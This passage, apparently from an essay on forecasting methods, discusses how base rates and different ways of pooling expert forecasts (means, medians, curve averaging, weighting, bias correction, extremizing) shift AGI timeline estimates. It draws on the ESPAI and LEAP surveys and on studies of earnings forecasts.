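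But years may be the wrong thing to count. If each unit of research effort has had the same chance of success, the formula gives a 50% chance of AGI by the time total effort has doubled. If the total hours ever spent on AI research double every ten years, the 50% date is 2036. If one counts computing power instead, and the total ever used doubles every year, the date is 2027. From the same 70 years of history, the formula gives dates up to 70 years apart, depending on whether one counts years, research hours or computing power.

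The choice of base rate determines whether the correction raises or lowers the forecast, so advising experts to "respect the base rate" doesn't tell them whether to expect AGI sooner or later. LEAP's experts put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%. Moving this halfway toward the base rate from counting years lowers it to 33%, while moving it halfway toward the 81% from counting research hours raises it to about 60%.

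Over short horizons, extending the current trend is a base rate with a track record. Individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a rule that did this, and for AI benchmarks it has been much more accurate than assuming no change. Similarly, Bradshaw and colleagues found that extending near-term earnings forecasts beat forecasting the distant years directly. For AGI, though, someone must also decide what level of the trend counts as AGI. Kokotajlo put the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20, but the project's full model implies 32 in the median case, which at a five-month doubling time delays it by about three and a half months. For a milestone as loosely defined as AGI, the same kind of disagreement can shift the forecast by decades.

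## Which ways of pooling beat the plain average

To compare a panel's forecast with a base rate, a planner must first combine the panel's answers into a single number. Most people use a plain average, and statisticians have spent more than fifty years looking for something better. Nearly all the alternatives rely on extra information about the forecasters, such as which way they usually err or how much their evidence overlaps, and that information is often too poor to be worth using.

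### Averaging dates and averaging curves

Suppose five people date the same milestone to 2030, 2032, 2035, 2045 and 2108. The mean is 2050 and the median is 2035. Someone who takes the mean assumes that errors are about as likely in one direction as the other, and that nobody is wildly wrong. If so, the mean is more precise than the median. For example, with independent, normally distributed errors, a large panel needs about 57% more people for its median to be as precise as its mean.

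Timelines rarely meet those conditions. Among the ESPAI respondents who answered in years, the median respondent gave full automation of labor a 50% chance of happening within 70 years. Adamczewski reports that the mean answer was about 784,000 years, because some people gave enormous numbers. The median isn't affected by how large those extreme answers are, but when a panel splits into two camps, one more panelist can move it by decades.

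Surveys that collect probabilities for several dates have more to work with. The usual method is to average the probabilities for each year:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i F_i(t),$$

where *F<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is forecaster *i*'s probability that the event will have happened by year *t*. This suits a panel in which one forecaster has the right theory and nobody knows which one. If each forecaster holds a different piece of the truth, the result is too wide. Take two forecasters whose curves are normal, with a standard deviation of 4 years, and centered on 2036 and 2044. The average curve has a standard deviation of 5.7 years, so consulting a second person has made us less certain than either of them.

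The alternative is to average the years that the forecasters give for the same probability. In the example, this produces a curve centered on 2040 with a standard deviation of 4. That is still no narrower than one person's curve, although two people with independent evidence should together know more than one.

Averaging log-odds gives extreme answers the most influence:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

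Averaging log-odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of odds, which Adamczewski rejected for ESPAI because so many answers were at or near 0 or 1. When he limited the answers to between 10% and 90%, averaging their log-odds gave roughly the same curve as the plain average of the original probabilities. He thinks those limits are too severe, since half the respondents were asked for the years at which they would give 10% and 90%. Using the plain average on ESPAI therefore in effect discounts forecasters who are very sure.

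### How the choices moved ESPAI's date

AI Impacts based its 2047 date for HLMI on the mean of 1,714 fitted curves. Adamczewski reran the analysis with the median, with curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points, and with the tasks and occupations questions merged into one.

| Version | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks question, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
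| Occupations question, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, exact curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The choice of question mattered most. Moving from tasks to occupations delays the 50% date by 63 years and the 80% date by more than seven centuries. Adamczewski's 2110 for occupations is slightly earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published. Merging the two questions avoids choosing between them, and Adamczewski resampled the occupations answers to give both questions equal weight. He has moderate confidence that this is an improvement. Of the first 20 articles he found that cited the survey, seven gave a date for either question. Six gave only the tasks date and one gave both, so most readers had seen only the earlier date.

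Replacing the mean with the median also made a large difference, mainly to the shape of the curve. In every case he plotted, the median gave lower probabilities than the mean for early years and higher ones for late years. In his version, the chance rises from 20% to 80% over 55 years, compared with 79 years under the old method for the tasks question and 792 for the occupations question.

The 2843 date shows how the mean stretches a curve. If a fifth of respondents see practically no chance that full automation ever happens, the mean can't rise much above 80%, even if everyone else is certain. The median passes 80% as soon as half of the respondents do. Adamczewski found that answers to the occupations question for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0 and near 1, so neither the mean nor the median describes a typical respondent's view of those years.

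Adamczewski's pooled curves barely moved when he replaced the fitted curves, which look like the weakest part of the original analysis. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can't in general pass through three points, and more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by several hundred. An error of ten percentage points for one person in 1,714 has almost no effect on an average of probabilities. It would have distorted an average of log-odds much more, so anyone who switches to that method needs to fix the curves first.

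Adamczewski would rather not publish a 50% date. He suggests saying that full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably (80%) will be by 2103. This is harder to quote than 2047, but the three rows of the table do not agree well on either figure, and a reader who sees a wide range is less likely to mistake a choice of method for a finding.

### Weighting forecasters by their record

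If some forecasters are better than others, it seems wasteful to count them equally. When their errors are independent, the best weight for forecaster *i* is

$$w_i = \frac{1/v_i}{\sum_j 1/v_j},$$

where *v<sub>i</sub>* is that person's mean squared error. Someone whose typical error is half as large gets four times the weight.

Errors in a panel are seldom independent, and allowing for this makes the weights unstable. For two forecasters with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the best weight on the first is

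$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

Suppose two forecasters' typical errors are 2 and 3 years, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, the better forecaster gets a weight of 86% and the worse one 14%. If ρ is 0.8, the weights are 124% and −24%, so the worse forecaster's answer serves only to correct the better one's error. Ten past questions are too few to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.8, so a researcher could easily give the worse forecaster a weight with the wrong sign.

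*Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) covers more than 200 works going back to Laplace. Studies since the 1960s found almost unanimously that combining forecasts improves accuracy, and simple ways of combining them often did about as well as complicated ones. Newbold and Granger (1974) found that weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly and that it was better to ignore the correlations, which Winkler and Makridakis (1983) confirmed. Makridakis and colleagues (1982) included two ways of combining forecasts in a competition between forecasting methods on 1,001 economic series. Both did well, and the simple average did better than the weighted one.

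The plain average is also hard to beat when pooling experts' forecasts. In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested methods including trimmed means, weights by past performance and statistically optimal weights on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Few of them beat the equal-weighted average for economic growth and unemployment, though several did better on inflation. But when many methods are tested, some will win by luck, and after allowing for this, Genre and colleagues cautioned against assuming that the gains would last.

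Luck affects individual records too. If a panel has scored two equally good forecasters on eight questions, and their errors are normal and independent, there is about a one-in-three chance that one will appear to have at least twice the squared error of the other. Equity analysts build up records faster. An analyst who covers 15 companies makes 60 quarterly forecasts a year, but a researcher would need a little over 300 to be reasonably sure that one analyst's squared error was 20% smaller than another's. That takes more than five years, by which time the analyst may have changed jobs. Panel members come and go as well. In a long sample of the European Central Bank's growth forecasts, 101 forecasters took part at least once, but only about half answered in a typical round.

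Even knowing exactly which forecasters are most accurate may improve the pooled forecast only slightly, because weighting reduces their individual errors but not the error they share. Suppose ten forecasters share an error of 6 years, and their individual errors are typically 3 years for half of them and 5 years for the rest. The plain average is typically off by 6.14 years and the best weighted average by 6.11, an improvement of about eleven days.

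Weighting by record can also do harm if forecasters copy one another. On Estimize, people who had looked at others' forecasts were individually more accurate but added less to the average. Weighting by record would give them more weight. A better measure is how much worse the pooled forecast gets without one person's forecasts. Grok 4 did very well on this test among the AI models.

Weighting by recency has a simpler justification, which is that a newer forecast usually includes the news that was available to the older ones. A common rule halves a forecast's weight after every *h* months, so one that is *a* months old gets a weight of

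$$2^{-a/h}.$$

If a forecast's weight halved every year, the answers researchers gave to ESPAI in late 2023 would have counted about 18% as much in spring 2026 as answers given that spring. Weighting by recency goes wrong when a burst of forecasts follows one headline, because the headline is then counted many times. In a single LEAP wave, everyone answers within about three weeks, so recency hardly matters.

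### Correcting earnings forecasts

Subtracting a known bias is the most obvious way to improve on an average. Researchers have trained statistical models to predict the bias in earnings forecasts separately for each company and month.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts companies by questions such as whether last year's earnings were above some threshold, and predicts that a company will earn the average for its group. Their forest had 2,000 trees. For forecasts up to a year ahead, they trained it on the most recent year of data, so that it would follow changes in the analysts' habits. The inputs included 67 financial ratios for each company and figures on the economy as a whole, but the most useful input was the analysts' own forecast. The results cover 1986 to 2019, with over a million monthly observations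 at each horizon:

| Horizon | Analysts' average error | Model's average error | Analysts' typical miss | Model's typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 3 cents too high | Under 0.1 cents | $0.28 | $0.28 |
| One year | 15 cents too high | 3 cents too high | $0.83 | $0.82 |
| Two years | 38 cents too high | Under 0.5 cents | $1.42 | $1.38 |

At two years, the model removed practically all of the bias but reduced the typical miss (the square root of the mean squared error) by less than 3%, because most of what makes a company's earnings hard to forecast is unrelated to bias.

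The random forest's complexity may not have added much either. Subtracting a flat 38 cents from every two-year forecast would have reduced the analysts' mean squared error by 0.38², or about 0.15, while the forest reduced it by 0.11. The comparison favors the flat correction, because nobody knew in 1986 that 38 cents was the right figure. Still, the result fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that simpler models do as well.

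*Expectations Matter* tested many versions of machine-learning earnings forecasts and found that 80% of them failed to beat the analysts. The most accurate version consistently beat them by correcting errors that were predictable from the analysts' past errors, the level of the forecast and the share price. Its advantage has narrowed in recent years but is still large for small companies. Machine forecasts can also be biased. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) reports that they were nearly unbiased one year ahead but overreacted strongly to news at two years.

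Bianchi and colleagues beat the analysts by a much wider margin, according to the NBER. They forecast earnings growth for companies as a group, where mistakes the analysts share make up more of the error. A panel's AGI date is more like a forecast for the group than one for a single company, because averaging has already removed most of the panelists' individual errors. But the Bianchi model learned from data going back to 1970, including thousands of economic series and about a million newspaper articles.

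They also let the model's forecast differ from the analysts' only if the change would have improved accuracy in tests on the period just before. A panel of AI forecasters could apply the same rule to its own median after each batch of questions resolves.

### A bias can reverse

Corrections for the whole panel carry a risk that averaging doesn't, because the bias may have changed since anyone measured it. Suppose a panel's average error was *b*₁ in one period and will be *b*₂ in the next. Subtracting *b*₁ leaves an average error of *b*₂ − *b*₁, which is smaller than *b*₂ only if

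$$\frac{b_2}{b_1} > \frac{1}{2}.$$

Subtracting a past bias from new forecasts helps only if more than half of that bias remains. In Guedj and Bouchaud's earnings data, a large bias nearly vanished within a few years in the mid-1990s. Subtracting the old figure would then have made forecasts that were about right too low.

AI forecasts can fail it too. In 2021 superforecasters expected a best score of 13% on the MATH benchmark and the result was 50%, so the odds were 6.7 times what they had forecast. Imagine a reader who concluded that forecasters of AI are too cautious, and who later multiplied the odds in the AI Digest's median forecasts for the end of 2025 by 6.7:

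| Benchmark | Forecast | After the correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 98% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 92% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 91% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 82% | 40.7% |

Only the Cybench forecast improves. These forecasts were also too low on average, but their error in log-odds was only about a seventh of the earlier one. The two panels had different people answering questions about different tests, as is usual when someone applies a general lesson about AI forecasters to a new survey.

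People shifting AI dates earlier at the end of 2026 are in the same position. Todd found that most of the recent forecasts were too slow, but forecasters know this and have been adjusting. For example, LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion, and he says it is the one forecast where he may have been too optimistic. Raising a figure like his further would probably increase the error.

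The lesson from grading a forecast can change within months. Lifland and Kokotajlo's February 2026 grades for *AI 2027* implied later dates, but by November Lifland and colleagues were moving their own dates earlier.

A smaller correction is safer. Let the true bias be *b*, and suppose someone estimates it from *n* past errors with a standard deviation of σ and subtracts a fraction *k* of the estimate. The expected squared error due to the bias is then

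$$(1-k)^2\,b^2 + k^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

which is smallest when

$$k = \frac{b^2}{b^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

With four settled milestones, a shared error of 6 years and a true bias of 2 years, *k* is 0.31, so the forecaster should subtract 31% of the estimated bias. This partial correction leaves a squared error of 2.8, compared with 4 for no correction and 9 for the full one. But the formula needs the true bias, which is what the forecaster is trying to estimate, so in practice *k* is a guess. A low guess also does less harm if the bias has shrunk. Subtracting half of the old bias helps as long as more than a quarter of it remains, a condition the AI Digest's forecasts would not have met.

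### Extremizing

The plain average can be wrong even when every expert is unbiased and weighs the evidence correctly. Suppose the panel from the revision test has five experts, who all start from 2050 and each have one piece of private evidence as reliable as that starting point. The evidence averages 2040, and each expert moves halfway toward their own, so their forecasts average 2045.

If the five pieces are all different, 2045 is too late. Someone who could see everything would count 2050 once and the five pieces once each:

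$$\frac{2050 + 5 \times 2040}{6} \approx 2041.7.$$

The average of the five experts' forecasts in effect counts their shared starting point, 2050, five times. Moving the average further from 2050 corrects this.

Now suppose the five experts have all read the same report, which points to 2040. Then there are only two pieces of information, 2050 and 2040, and the right answer is 2045. Extremizing to 2041.7 would count the report five times.

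The general formula for a starting point *s* and an average forecast *f̄* is

$$s + a\,(\bar f - s), \quad a = \frac{2n}{1+n},$$

where *n* is the number of independent pieces of evidence that the panel's evidence is worth, and each piece is as reliable as the starting point. With five different pieces, *a* is 1.67. With one shared piece, *a* is 1 and the average stands. The multiplier can't exceed 2, however large the panel. If the errors in the experts' evidence have a correlation of ρ, then *n* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), as it was for the language models whose errors moved together.

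Suppose the starting point and each piece of evidence have a typical error of 10 years. The table compares the plain average with one that someone has extremized by 1.67 without knowing how much evidence the experts share:

| Correlation between the experts' evidence | Correct pooled date | Typical error of the plain average | Typical error after extremizing by 1.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all different) | 2041.7 | 5.5 years | 4.1 years |
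| 0.5 | 2043.8 | 6.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 1 (all the same) | 2045 | 7.1 years | 8.5 years |

The break-even correlation is about 0.38. Below it, this much extremizing helps, and above it the plain average is better.

The spread of the answers gives some idea of the correlation, but only if the experts answered separately. In this example, five experts with different evidence would typically disagree by about 5 years, while five with the same evidence would all say 2045. If experts with different evidence can see one another's forecasts and move toward the middle, they may end up looking as though they have the same evidence, and a reader would then leave the average alone when it needed extremizing. Carelessness has the opposite effect, because random mistakes make experts with the same evidence look as though they have different evidence.

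Ville Satopää and colleagues reported in 2014 that extremizing, which pushes the average log-odds away from even, improved pooled forecasts in a geopolitical tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. But the method assumed even odds as the starting point, and for AGI that assumption can push the forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose five experts all start from a 20% chance of AGI by some year, and each finds independent evidence that raises it to 30%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 1.71, so all five together raise the chance to about 79%. Someone who assumed the experts had started from 50% would read their 30% as evidence against AGI, and multiplying the log-odds by 1.67 would lower the pooled forecast to about 20%.

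Nobody knows what starting points AGI forecasters use. Some may begin with an earlier survey's date, others with a trend line or a company leader's remark. Their evidence also seems to overlap a great deal. The right multiplier for an AI panel is therefore probably not much above 1. Experts from unconnected fields who answered without seeing each other's forecasts would justify a larger one.

### What each method needs

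Panels on AI timelines already collect the data that the simplest pooling methods need. The other methods need either a track record, which forecasters are only starting to build, or facts about the forecasters that nobody collects.

| Method | What it needs | Whether AI panels have it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or median of dates | One date from each person | Yes |
| Average of probabilities for each year | Several points on each person's curve | Yes, ESPAI and LEAP collect three |
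| Average of log-odds | No answers at 0 or 1, or an agreed cap | Only with a cap |
| Weights by record | Many settled questions that the same people answered | Not ESPAI, which invites new people each round. LEAP's record is still short |
| Weights by recency | The date of each forecast | Yes, but it matters mainly on Metaculus |
| Subtracting a bias | Past errors on similar questions, and a bias that persists | A few errors on benchmarks and revenue, and none on AGI |
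| Extremizing | A known starting point, and how much evidence people share | No |

The blind test suggested earlier for LEAP, in which panelists list their sources, would help fill the last row. Also asking them what they thought before they looked anything up would supply the starting point.

### Scoring the methods against one another

The Forecasting Research Institute could settle much of the argument by applying every pooling method to the same LEAP answers and scoring the results. It would have to publish the exact rules before the questions resolve, including the cap on log-odds, the multiplier for extremizing and the fraction of past bias to subtract. Otherwise someone could afterward pick the settings that happened to work.

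LEAP's questions about quantities ask for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, so each method would produce three figures. A standard penalty for a forecast *x* of percentile *q*, when the outcome is *A*, is

$$q\,(A - x) \text{ if } A \ge x, \qquad (1-q)\,(x - A) \text{ if } A < x.$$

If a method puts the 75th percentile of a time horizon at 4 hours, it gets a penalty of 1.5 when the outcome is 6 hours and 0.5 when the outcome is 2 hours. This score penalizes ranges that are too narrow or too wide, as well as misplaced medians, so it would show whether averaging the experts' curves produces a range that is too wide. The institute would again need to put the questions on a common scale, so that one question measured in billions doesn't determine the result.

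The plain median would be the benchmark. An 80% chance of detecting a rival that beats it on 60% of questions in the long run requires about 190 independent questions, or about 47 if the rival beats it on 70%. LEAP's first ten waves had 50 to 60 questions in total, many on related subjects, so for several years the contest could only reveal a method that was much better. With seven rivals, each having a 5% chance of looking significantly better by accident, the chance that at least one will is about 30%. Genre and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the best method's margin with the margin that the best of so many methods would get by chance, and the institute could do the same.

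It should also report results separately for questions on which forecasters expected faster change than the starting figure implied and those on which they expected slower change. When progress outruns nearly every forecast, extremizing and subtracting a past bias toward caution will both look good on questions of the first kind simply because they raise the figure. On questions of the second kind, extremizing lowers the figure, while subtracting the bias still raises it.

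The institute can begin without new surveys because it already holds the individual answers to its 2025 questions, many of which don't settle until the end of 2030. It could publish its rules now, four years before those outcomes are known.
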